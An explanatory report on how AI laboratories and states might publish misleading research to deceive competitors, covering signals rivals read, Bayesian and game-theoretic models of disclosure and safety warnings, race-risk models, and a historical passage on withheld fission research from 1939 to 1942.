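# Deliberately misleading research publications in AI competition, and how to detect them

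## How rivals read published research, and how it can mislead them

A misleading publication is a paper, report or technical claim meant to make readers believe something false about its author's work or progress. In artificial intelligence, the readers who matter most are competitors. Companies and governments decide how fast to build, what to fund and what to restrict partly by estimating how far their rivals have got, and published research informs that estimate. An author who distorts a rival's estimate might gain time, scare the rival off, or lead its researchers to pursue an approach that doesn't work.

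Competitors read announcements meant for other people. On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it started a programme to help defenders repair them. Ding (2026) points out in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that the announcement, besides alerting defenders to flaws they had to patch, showed competitors that Anthropic had a model able to find them. Ding adds that public records cannot establish whether the announcement changed the release plans of OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival.

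A much weaker signal, such as a rumour, can be enough to redirect a rival's research. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI's researchers heard rumours on 1 September 2026 that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. They redirected the company's best model, a new internal one, to the remaining problems, and a week later OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids.

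### What a competitor can learn from a paper

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists what an AI group can choose to release. It may publish only its main findings or report them in full, and it may also share its code, its data, the trained model, or a finished tool that takes little skill to use. The paper is about misuse, but the list is just as useful for thinking about competitors, because the items differ in how far the reader has to take the author's word. Readers have to trust a result published on its own, but they can check claims about an open-weight model by running it, since anyone can download its trained parameters.

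Results are usually scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Rivals use these scores to judge how far ahead or behind they are, and can easily infer too much from them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the disclosures of thirteen companies and found that none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a model scored well because it is capable or because it was trained on the answers.

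A complete account of methods is more useful to a competitor than a benchmark score because the competitor can copy the methods, and an account of failed attempts helps it avoid repeating them. Competitors can also use figures for cost and training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Israeli company AI21 Labs, for instance, gave a figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024. A rival can compare such figures with benchmark scores to judge whether a developer has found a more efficient method or has simply bought more chips, and whether the rival could afford to do the same.

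A paper's publication date shows only that the work existed by then. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that DeepMind introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, to keep competitors from benefiting. A reader who takes the date of an embargoed paper as the date of the work will think DeepMind did the work at least six months later than it did.

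Rivals can also learn about a research group from its papers' author lists. *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, Hoover Institution, 2026) counts 356 researchers across seven papers by the Chinese company DeepSeek, with a core of 31 who appear on all seven. Of the 271 with traceable affiliations, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. A rival can use bylines and career records alone to estimate how large DeepSeek's research group is, how stable its core is, and how little it depends on foreign training. Author lists can also reveal departures. Nolan cites an analysis by the data company Zeki, which found that 13 of the 29 people named on the paper about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, have since left.

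Last, a competitor can notice what a rival has not published. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* records that Meta released no technical report for its flagship model Llama 4, and that Google was late with the documents for Gemini 2.5. These gaps are hard to interpret. A group may not publish on a topic because it has found something valuable, because the work went badly, because a lawyer advised against it, or because nobody had time to write it up.

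### What leading laboratories publish in late 2026

Leading AI companies publish a good deal about what their models can do and very little about how they made them. According to the *Research and Development* chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration of several of their most resource-intensive systems. Wan and colleagues, who score companies out of 100 on their openness, found that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that drop came from a harder test, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new and others had become stricter. Only IBM and the enterprise-software company Writer disclosed the compute of their final training run or the cost of their model, while OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on all nine compute indicators. The 2025 scores describe the companies'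 flagship models as of May that year.

Formal papers are even scarcer. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his team searched the literature for papers and preprints led by any of 317 AI start-ups that had reached a valuation above a billion dollars. In *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (2026), 许 reports that more than half had never led one, and that at OpenAI, which has about 4,500 employees, only eight people had published five or more. The search left out blog posts and company technical reports, where AI companies announce most of their work, so it is stronger evidence that they avoid journals and preprint servers than that they disclose nothing. One researcher quoted in the article attributes the reticence to commercial incentives, because a drug company can patent what it publishes, whereas an AI company usually gains little by disclosing an advance.

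One exception came in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of the company's internal figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better. *模型太强而不敢发布* (刘, 2026) gives them as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that striking abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared once the figure fell below 0.8. Competitors can compare their own models with these figures if they trust them and can reproduce OpenAI's measurement.

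The larger gap in the public record is models that outsiders have never used. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released. Some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI described the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". It is less clear whether the gap will last. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. Participants also named pressures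 against secrecy, including the need to sell, leaks by insiders, and a culture of boasting.

Outside evaluators do not fully close the gap. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what they can publish, out of concern for trade secrets. A rival in late 2026 should therefore treat a laboratory's released models as a lower bound on what the laboratory can do.

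### From keeping quiet to making things up

This secrecy is not deception in itself. Withholding means keeping results unpublished without saying anything false, and most organisations do it. Selective disclosure means publishing true results but leaving out others, so that the whole gives a false picture. Exaggeration means presenting a real result as larger, more general or more certain than the evidence supports. Fabrication means reporting data or results that nobody obtained.

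There is no sharp line between the first two, as an episode at DeepMind illustrates. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told the Financial Times that the laboratory had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models. Each such decision, taken alone, is withholding. But if a laboratory publishes favourable comparisons and holds back unfavourable ones, a reader who averages the published papers will rate its models too highly, even if every number in those papers is correct. The same researchers said that DeepMind had also held back work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which self-promotion alone doesn't easily explain. A general wish to keep secrets from competitors is not enough to call the result a misleading publication, which would require evidence that somebody wanted readers to draw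 the wrong conclusion.

The less a listener can check, the more room a speaker has to exaggerate or fabricate. Economists use the term cheap talk for a statement that the speaker can make freely and the listener cannot check. Verifiable disclosure is a statement that comes with evidence the listener can check, so the speaker can stay silent but cannot lie. Anthropic's Mythos announcement contained both. A software maker that receives details of a flaw can confirm that the flaw exists, but a reader without access to the model has no comparable way to confirm its general ability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed the presentation as "fear-based marketing".

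The closest thing to an experiment on whether competitors in an AI race would lie to one another is *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise in which participants act as governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games and reports that in most of them players pursued underhand projects in private while condemning such conduct in public. In one example, a team playing Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing the frontier before the safety research is complete, then carries on in secret. The rules allow secret actions, and players risk no lawsuits, resignations or loss of scientific reputation, so real organisations would probably deceive less readily than players do. Still, the games show that people placed in a competitor's position think of deception without a theorist suggesting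 it.

### Five false beliefs a publication could aim at

A laboratory may want to look as if it is behind so that its rivals have less reason to hurry. They may then keep to their planned schedule or put engineers on products instead of research, and a government that is watching may see no need for new export controls. In Ding's formal model of this motive, a competitor gains more from speeding up when it infers that the other side has pulled ahead but can still be caught. A laboratory can appear behind just by withholding research, and modest papers about old models will strengthen that impression. The giveaway is usually a capability with no published precursor, such as a product or a mathematical proof that the known models could not have produced, but leaks also expose the deception.

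Pretending to be further ahead than one is is harder to sustain, because others are likely to ask for proof. A rival who believes the claim may give up the contest and specialise elsewhere, or may rush and cut short its own safety tests, in which case the deception would backfire. The rival's choice depends largely on whether the lead looks beatable. If outsiders can use the model, they can quickly expose a false claim through independent testing or replication, which means repeating a study's work independently to see whether the reported result appears. Neither check is possible while the model is kept internal, and because so many of the most advanced models are unreleased, exaggeration is harder to detect than it was when companies released their best work.

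A third aim is to misdirect attention. A group could publish steadily on robotics while working mainly on something else, hoping that competitors will follow it into robotics or leave its real field uncontested. Hiring can expose this, because an organisation can publish on any topic but has to recruit for the work it is really doing. Zeki's analysts used only public information to compare the specialities of people joining and leaving DeepMind over twelve months, and found a net loss in language models and a net gain in robotics and in machine learning for science. Equipment purchases can also reveal what an organisation is really working on.

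Cost is the easiest of the five to misstate without giving a false number. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its Granite 3 8B model cost a total of about $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for trial runs to choose settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run, and $2 million for later training and its experiments. If IBM had quoted only the final run, the figure would have been accurate but only a fifth of the total. A rival misled in this way may set too small a budget and fail, or spend months looking for an efficiency trick that does not exist. Policymakers may conclude that restricting chips achieves nothing. A reader can catch the error by checking which expenses the figure covers, then comparing it with the chips and electricity that the developer is known to have. A proof of training, meaning records or cryptographic evidence that let a verifier check that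 a developer trained a model in the way claimed, would be stronger evidence.

The last false belief is that a promising method does not work. A rival who accepts it will drop the method or never start, which leaves the author with less competition. Negative results suit this purpose well because a good method can fail when experimenters try it at too small a scale, choose poor settings or make a mistake in their code. A discouraging paper can therefore report a real experiment accurately and still mislead. Honest groups also publish mistaken failures of this sort, so a deceiver can claim to have made an innocent mistake. A rival can test the negative result by trying the method under better conditions. It can also check whether the group keeps hiring specialists in the method, which would be a reason to doubt the reported failure.

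### How far a paper should change a rival's mind

A rival who knows that some papers mislead need not ignore them all. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the right amount of trust. In its most convenient form it runs:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

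Suppose a rival gives even odds that a laboratory is ahead, and the laboratory then publishes a paper reporting that a promising method failed. If such a paper appears with probability 0.8 when the laboratory is behind and 0.2 when it is ahead and deceiving, the likelihood ratio for "the laboratory is ahead" is 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter. The odds change from 1:1 to 1:4, so the rival's probability that the laboratory is ahead falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

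Counting cases gives the same result. Of 100 laboratories in this position, 50 are ahead and 50 are behind. Ten of those ahead and 40 of those behind publish the paper, so ten of the 50 papers are deceptive. The rival is right to lower its estimate of the chance that the laboratory is ahead, but in one case out of five the laboratory is still ahead.

Now suppose that laboratories that are ahead publish such papers as often as the others, with probability 0.8. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the rival learns nothing from the paper and its estimate of the chance that the laboratory is ahead should stay at 0.5. This kind of deception depends on other laboratories being honest, and it becomes less effective as it becomes more common, provided that readers notice. A rival that still assumes leading laboratories publish such papers with probability 0.2 will wrongly keep cutting its estimate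 from 0.5 to 0.2. Rivals have to guess these frequencies from past conduct and from what the author stands to gain, because they cannot look them up.

A competitor can apply the same arithmetic to a laboratory's silence. Under the first set of numbers, the likelihood ratio for a laboratory that publishes no such paper is 0.8 / 0.2, which raises the chance that it is ahead to 0.8. This inference works only if leading and trailing laboratories have different publishing habits, and in late 2026 their habits are often the same. If a company never discloses its training compute, whether it is doing well or badly, another report without the figure has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A change in habit could be more informative. AI21 Labs, for example, gave its training compute in 2024 but left it out in 2025. Before reading much into that, a competitor would have to estimate how often companies with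 nothing to hide stop publishing such figures. They probably did so fairly often in a year when openness was falling across the industry.

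## When misleading a rival pays, and when silence or truth pays more

A lab deciding how far to trust a competitor's papers can ask what the competitor would gain by misleading it. Game theorists approach this by looking for an equilibrium, in which neither side would gain by changing only its own way of publishing or of reading the other's papers. The method assumes that both sides calculate well and know each other's motives. Real labs meet these assumptions only roughly, so equilibrium models are more reliable for predicting the direction of an incentive than for predicting how often anyone lies.

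### Claims that nobody can check

Cheap talk carries no information between outright opponents. If every laboratory wants to look as if it is behind and can say so without penalty, they will all say it whether or not it is true, so the statement's likelihood ratio is 1.

Cheap talk can be somewhat useful when the two sides' interests partly overlap. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender whose message influences a receiver's decision. In equilibrium, the sender in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth falls in. Under further assumptions, the receiver does better the closer the two sides' preferences are.

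A small example shows why the message has to be vague. Suppose a laboratory's progress is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the laboratory wants its rival to believe a figure 0.1 above the truth. The rival can't trust exact statements, because if it believed "0.5", a laboratory at 0.4 would say "0.5" too. It can trust two vague messages if laboratories below 0.3 say "low" and the others say "high". The rival's best estimates are then the midpoints of the two ranges, 0.15 and 0.65. A laboratory at exactly 0.3 would like the rival to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so it has no preference between the messages. Laboratories below 0.3 prefer "low" and those above it prefer "high", so none gains by lying. If laboratories want to shift the estimate by 0.25 or more, no dividing line gives them all a reason to tell the truth, and the rival learns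 nothing.

Competing AI laboratories often want to shift each other's estimates by a lot, so an unsupported claim about progress should do little to change a competitor's mind. It can still deceive a competitor that misjudges the author's motives, for example by taking a modest paper for ordinary academic work without considering whether the author wanted rivals to read it.

### Claims that come with proof

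When a speaker can prove what it says, listeners can also learn from its silence. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller cannot lie about the number but may say as little as he likes. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude there are exactly six, because with seven he could have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best to state the exact number.

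*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a salesman who may hide data but not misreport them. The result holds if communication is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is hiding something.

AI laboratories rarely meet either condition. Publishing can give away methods, and a competitor often doesn't know whether a laboratory has anything to publish. According to *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, the buyers' reasoning fails when they are unsure whether the seller has the information. Suppose that of 100 laboratories, 40 never ran a hacking test, 30 ran it and did well, and 30 ran it and did badly. If only those that did well publish, 70 stay silent, and 30 of these did badly. Grossman's buyers would put the chance that a silent laboratory did badly at 100%, but a competitor here should put it at 43%.

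Demonstrations are also more useful for exposing laboratories that exaggerate their capabilities than those that hide them. If a laboratory claims a capability, competitors can ask for a demonstration and become suspicious if none comes. But a laboratory can hardly prove that it lacks a capability, since it could demonstrate an older model and keep the new one hidden. So when laboratories want to look weak, one that really is behind can't distinguish itself from a leader that is pretending.

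### Discouraging a rival with the truth

A laboratory with a real lead may not need to deceive anyone, because proving the lead can make a rival slow down. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. Each firm chooses how hard to work and sees only its own progress. It can prove its first breakthrough without giving away the technology, as Samsung did with a video of its folding phone.

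The announcement discourages a rival that has not yet made its own first breakthrough. But a rival that has made it, or makes it later, works harder once it knows the race is close. It also keeps its own progress secret, so the announcing firm then knows less than its rival. Kocourek calculates that a firm should announce at once when breakthroughs are hard to make, because the rival will probably stay behind for a long time, and keep quiet when they are easy, because the rival will soon catch up. When the difficulty is in between, each firm is inclined to announce but would rather the other went first. Kocourek and Kováč returned to the problem in a 2026 paper of the same title which, by Ding's account, sets out when news of progress discourages a rival from continuing its research.

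News of progress had the opposite effect on OpenAI in the Navier–Stokes episode, which Ding cites as a documented case of a competitor responding to signs of progress. One episode is weak evidence, but it is consistent with a race in which the competitors think they are close.

Real papers also leak technology, though Kocourek assumes they don't. Ding cites Bhattacharya and Ritter's *Innovation and Communication* (1983) as an early study of disclosures that give rivals useful information. Anton and Yao, in *Patents, Invalidity, and the Strategic Transmission of Enabling Information*, argue that an innovator can still gain by disclosing usable knowledge because the disclosure signals strong capability. Firms may also publish true results to stop rivals from patenting them. Baker, Lichtman and Mezzetti (2000), in *Disclosure And Investment As Strategies In The Patent Race*, describe this as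 the conventional explanation for the surprising amount that research firms disclose.

A firm can waste a rival's money just by keeping quiet. In a 2015 model by Akcigit and Liu, which Kocourek summarises, a firm that finds a line of research is a dead end abandons it and says nothing, so its rival keeps spending money on it.

### Why advanced laboratories warn less often

Sometimes a laboratory has a reason to publish even though it would rather its rival learned nothing. Ding models this situation using a safety warning. Laboratory A has run a safety evaluation and may have found proof of a dangerous capability. It also knows whether it is advanced, meaning it has reached a technical milestone but its rival, laboratory B, could still catch up. If A has proof of danger, it can publish a warning or stay silent. B sees only whether a warning appears, then either keeps to its planned schedule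 or speeds up its next research effort.

A warning lets outsiders repair the problem, which benefits A, and may also bring an outside reward such as a subsidy. But A must spend resources preparing the warning, and it is worse off if B speeds up. An advanced laboratory loses more from B speeding up because it has a valuable lead to protect.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
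| q | Share of laboratories with a dangerous finding that are advanced | 0.6 |
| u | Probability that A is advanced at which B begins to gain from speeding up | 0.4 |
| K_H | Loss to an advanced laboratory if B speeds up | 2 |
| K_L | Loss to a less advanced laboratory if B speeds up | 1 |
| C | Highest possible cost of preparing a warning (all costs from 0 to C are equally likely) | 5 |
| b | Benefit to A from warning, before costs | 1.4, then 2.1 |

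The value of u comes from B's payoffs. Suppose speeding up is worth 10 to B if A is advanced and nothing otherwise. Either way, B spends 2 and, now that the danger is known to be real, takes on an accident risk equivalent to losing another 2. Speeding up then benefits B on average only if the probability that A is advanced exceeds 4/10.

Let x be the probability that B speeds up after a warning. An advanced laboratory expects to lose K_H × x, so it warns only if preparing the warning costs less than b − K_H × x. The share of laboratories of each kind that warn is therefore:

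advanced: (b − K_H × x) / C

less advanced: (b − K_L × x) / C

When x is above zero, the first share is smaller. Advanced laboratories stay silent more often, even though their evidence of danger is just as good.

B's best response depends on who is warning. Suppose that b = 1.4. If B never sped up, both kinds of laboratory would be equally likely to warn. A warning would then come from an advanced one with probability 0.6, so B would want to speed up. If B always sped up, an advanced laboratory would lose 2 to gain 1.4, so it would stay silent. Every warning would then come from a less advanced laboratory, and B would have no reason to speed up. In equilibrium, B speeds up just often enough that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory with probability 0.4, which leaves B indifferent between speeding up and not.

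Solving for that point gives x = b / b†, up to a maximum of 1, where

b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u)

With the example's numbers, B speeds up after every warning when the benefit from warning is b† = 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1) / 0.2 = 2.8. At b = 1.4, B speeds up after half of the warnings, and at b = 2.1, after three quarters. The formula applies only when q is larger than u. Otherwise B never speeds up, because even an average warning gives it too little reason to hurry.

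The results are easier to see as counts. Of every 1,000 laboratories with a dangerous finding, 600 are advanced and 400 are not:

| | b = 1.4 | b = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn | 48 | 72 |
| Less advanced laboratories that warn | 72 | 108 |
| All warnings | 120 | 180 |
| Probability that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Warnings after which B speeds up | 60 | 135 |

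If a government raised b from 1.4 to 2.1 with a subsidy, it would get 50% more warnings, but B would speed up more than twice as often. An analyst who looked only at which laboratories publish warnings would not notice the change, because the share of advanced laboratories among them would stay the same. That share is exactly constant only because B has a single threshold. Ding shows that if rivals differ in their costs of speeding up, the share rises slightly with the subsidy.

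In this model, silence works for advanced laboratories because most silent laboratories have found nothing dangerous, so B keeps to its schedule when it hears nothing. A confidential channel to the people who make the repairs would work even better. In another of Ding's examples, which uses different numbers, B speeds up after about 61% of public warnings when there is no confidential channel, and after about 8% when there is one.

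Nobody has estimated these quantities for real laboratories, and the model only partly fits the case that motivated it. When Anthropic warned about Claude Mythos Preview, it also published benchmark results, so competitors learned about Mythos's ability directly rather than inferring it from the warning. A week later OpenAI expanded its programme of trusted access to AI for cybersecurity, but that programme had been running since February. Ding cautions against counting a response as an acceleration before comparing it with the competitor's earlier plans and separating purely defensive measures from a push for new capabilities.

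### What changes when a warning can be false

No laboratory in Ding's model can lie. Every warning comes with proof of danger, so the only deception open to a laboratory is silence.

Suppose instead that laboratories with no dangerous finding could fake one and earn any subsidy or publicity, though nobody would have a real flaw to repair. If less advanced laboratories added 60 false warnings to the 120 true ones at b = 1.4, only 48 of 180 warnings, or 27%, would come from advanced laboratories. B would also be less sure that the danger was real, so speeding up would look safer and B's threshold would fall from 40% to about 33%. Since 27% is still below the threshold, B would stop reacting to warnings until the laboratories changed their behaviour. The people who repair software would have their own reasons to trust warnings less.

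*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) gives a more general model of cases between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure. Senders can lie, but lying lowers their payoff, and each further exaggeration lowers it by more than the last. The loss may come from later checks and penalties, the work of falsifying evidence, or a dislike of lying. In equilibrium, almost every sender exaggerates, and receivers allow for it, so they aren't fooled on average. Senders still exaggerate because receivers would discount an honest report too.

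Benchmark scores could easily work this way. If every laboratory reported the best of several runs, one that reported its average would look weaker than it was. Kartik also finds that the strongest senders bunch at the highest claims because they have no room left to exaggerate. A competitor can therefore learn less from the highest claims than from moderate ones, and needs independent tests most for the highest. The more lying harms the sender, the closer reports come to the truth.

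### Hiding a lead and faking one

A leader that understates its progress hopes to avoid being chased or, in the extreme case, attacked. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, using anything from covert cyberattacks on training runs to physical strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claim that the AI superpowers are already in it.

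In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy breaks the argument into three steps. First, China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field (about 70% likely). Second, China sabotages American AI development badly enough to delay it by at least six months (about 60%). Third, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%). Each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened, so the chance of all three is about 25%. These are one analyst's judgements, but they are high enough to give a leader in the AI race a reason to look slow. Delaney writes that if the United States thought sabotage and its own retreat very likely, its best strategy might be "to not (visibly) race in the first place".

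The motive to hide a project is dangerous because outsiders can't tell a state that is not racing from one that is racing in secret. A state that fears a hidden project may attack a rival that is telling the truth about having none. Hendrycks and colleagues want more transparency about data centres partly for this reason, since the standoff they describe is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing. Delaney likewise warns that each side is under pressure to break any agreement first if it isn't confident that the other is complying. Delaney also doubts that American projects are secure enough to keep Chinese intelligence out, and a paper that understates a laboratory's progress will not deceive a government that has read the laboratory's internal reports.

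A laggard has reasons to exaggerate its progress. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists several motives for disclosure in research races, including showing strength, showing commitment to the race, and driving out risk-averse competitors. A false claim might achieve the same if rivals believed it. Exaggeration could also attract investment that helps the laggard catch up. But if rivals think they can overtake the claimed lead, they may speed up, leaving the laggard further behind.

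Delaney mentions a stranger bluff, in which a state that is behind could claim to have planted malicious code in its rival's models. Even if the claim were false, the rival might hesitate to use those models for military work until it had checked them.

### Investors, recruits and staff read the same paper

A paper written to mislead a laboratory's rivals also reaches everybody else. If the laboratory understates its progress, investors may value it less and good researchers may go elsewhere. If it overstates its progress, regulators may scrutinize it, and investors who lose money may sue. Its staff know the truth in either case, and some will leave or talk to journalists.

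Economists have studied a milder version of this problem, in which companies may keep quiet but cannot lie. Ding cites a 1990 model by Wagenhofer of a company whose disclosures reach both the stock market and a rival that might act against it. The company wants to impress investors without provoking the rival, and this conflict can lead it to withhold information. A 2025 study by Heinle and colleagues found that companies with better long-term prospects had more reason to publish short-term earnings forecasts, even though the forecasts attract rival investment. So a company may accept stronger competition to impress investors.

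For a laboratory that wants to look weak, a false paper has to do better than silence, which is free and already hides a good deal. It pays only if:

extra chance that the rival holds back × value of its holding back > chance of exposure × loss from exposure + cost of other readers believing the paper

Suppose that a false paper makes the rival ten percentage points more likely to hold back, and that the rival holding back is worth $100 million to the publisher. The expected gain is $10 million. If the deception has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost $80 million, the expected loss is $4 million. A secret state programme that needs no investors and recruits by other means might therefore publish. Suppose a company would also lose $8 million because investors and recruits believed the paper. Its expected loss would be $12 million, which is more than the gain, so it should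 keep quiet.

A laggard that exaggerates its progress can attract investors and recruits, while a company that feigns weakness can put them off. Companies therefore have more reason to exaggerate than to feign weakness, and are restrained mainly by fear of exposure. States can feign weakness more easily. These are inferences from the incentives, and nobody seems to have measured the costs for AI laboratories.

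A laboratory that seldom publishes gains little from a false paper, since its silence attracts no attention. But one that has published steadily for years may feel it has to keep publishing when it starts to hide its best work, because a sudden stop would be a clue that it was hiding something.

### How a wrong estimate changes the race

Deceiving a rival about the size of a lead can also change how much risk the rival takes. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled two states racing to build a dangerous technology. Each state has a given research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety. If it is ahead in performance by d, its chance of winning is

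1 / (1 + e^(−m × d))

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a performance lead of 0.1, the chance of winning is about 52% when m is 1 and 73% when m is 10. The winner then uses the technology, and the probability of a disaster that harms both states is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

When both states know each other's capability, the danger comes from close races. If the tiniest lead decides the outcome, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by a number measuring how much each state minds losing to the other, up to a maximum of 1. If that number is 0.9, meaning the states are bitter rivals, a gap of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5. A gap of 0.09 gives only 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster if the leader wins.

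When each state knows only its own capability, the danger comes from states that know they are weak, fear they are behind and cut corners to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. Whether openness or secrecy is safer depends on m. In the main numerical example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness is safer while m is below 6 and secrecy is safer above that.

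States in this model cannot lie or choose what to reveal, so its implications for deception have to be inferred. If a leader that is far ahead pretends to be only slightly ahead, a rival that would have given up could cut corners to win instead. Proving the true lead would be safer and, in Kocourek's model, also better for the leader when breakthroughs are hard to make. Exaggerating capabilities can backfire too, as when false Soviet boasts about missiles in the 1950s helped provoke an American build-up. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented that race by credibly sharing its real capabilities.

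Concealment has sometimes prevented a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of South Africa, which assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990. It carried out no public tests and hid its progress from rivals. None of them built their own weapons in response, and the international reaction was moderate.

A false estimate can also hinder an agreement. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for coming first are high, whether the two can avoid a race depends on how far apart they are. If the leader has hidden its lead, the laggard may refuse terms it would have accepted had it known the truth.

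## Withheld fission research, 1939 to 1942, and what outsiders inferred from it

In 1939, physicists realised that nuclear fission, which had just been discovered, might lead to a bomb, and they had to decide whether to keep publishing their research. Historians can now read the secret papers of both sides and compare what physicists withheld with what their rivals concluded.

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany found that a neutron, one of the particles that make up nuclei, can split a uranium nucleus into two lighter ones, a process called fission. If each split releases enough new neutrons to split at least one more nucleus, a chain reaction follows. A controlled chain reaction can run a power station, and an extremely fast one can power a bomb. Whether uranium could sustain either depended mainly on how many neutrons each fission releases and how many of them the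 surrounding materials absorb, which nobody had yet measured.

### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) recounts that he persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret, and that in 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien and thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

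The discovery of fission made an atomic bomb more plausible. In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep fission work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris about the possibility of a bomb and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was studying fission, but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, so in March Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

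The Columbia group had reached the same result. Fermi gave in to Szilard and Edward Teller and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold the group's papers. Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled a plan to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals to record who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that the plan would work.

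Joliot refused in early April. By Weart's account, he believed in open science and needed to be first in order to raise money for nuclear power. He also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting, and he expected the manuscripts to reach Germany anyway. In their cable, the French said the proposal came too late because an American news service had reported that a group in Washington had seen neutrons from uranium. The service later described the French result as a confirmation, but the Washington group had seen a different kind of neutron, released seconds after fission and too rare to sustain a chain reaction.

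On 7 April Joliot's team sent *Nature* an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper unintentionally made a chain reaction look easier than it was. It appeared on 22 April, convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and helped to start official research programmes in at least two countries. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experiments. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. The paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to approach their Academy of Sciences.

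### Breit's voluntary censorship

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. According to The Register's *Royal Society unearths top secret nuclear research* (2007), the physicist Patrick Blackett sent the Royal Society four unpublished papers in November 1940, with an apology for forgetting them for some months.

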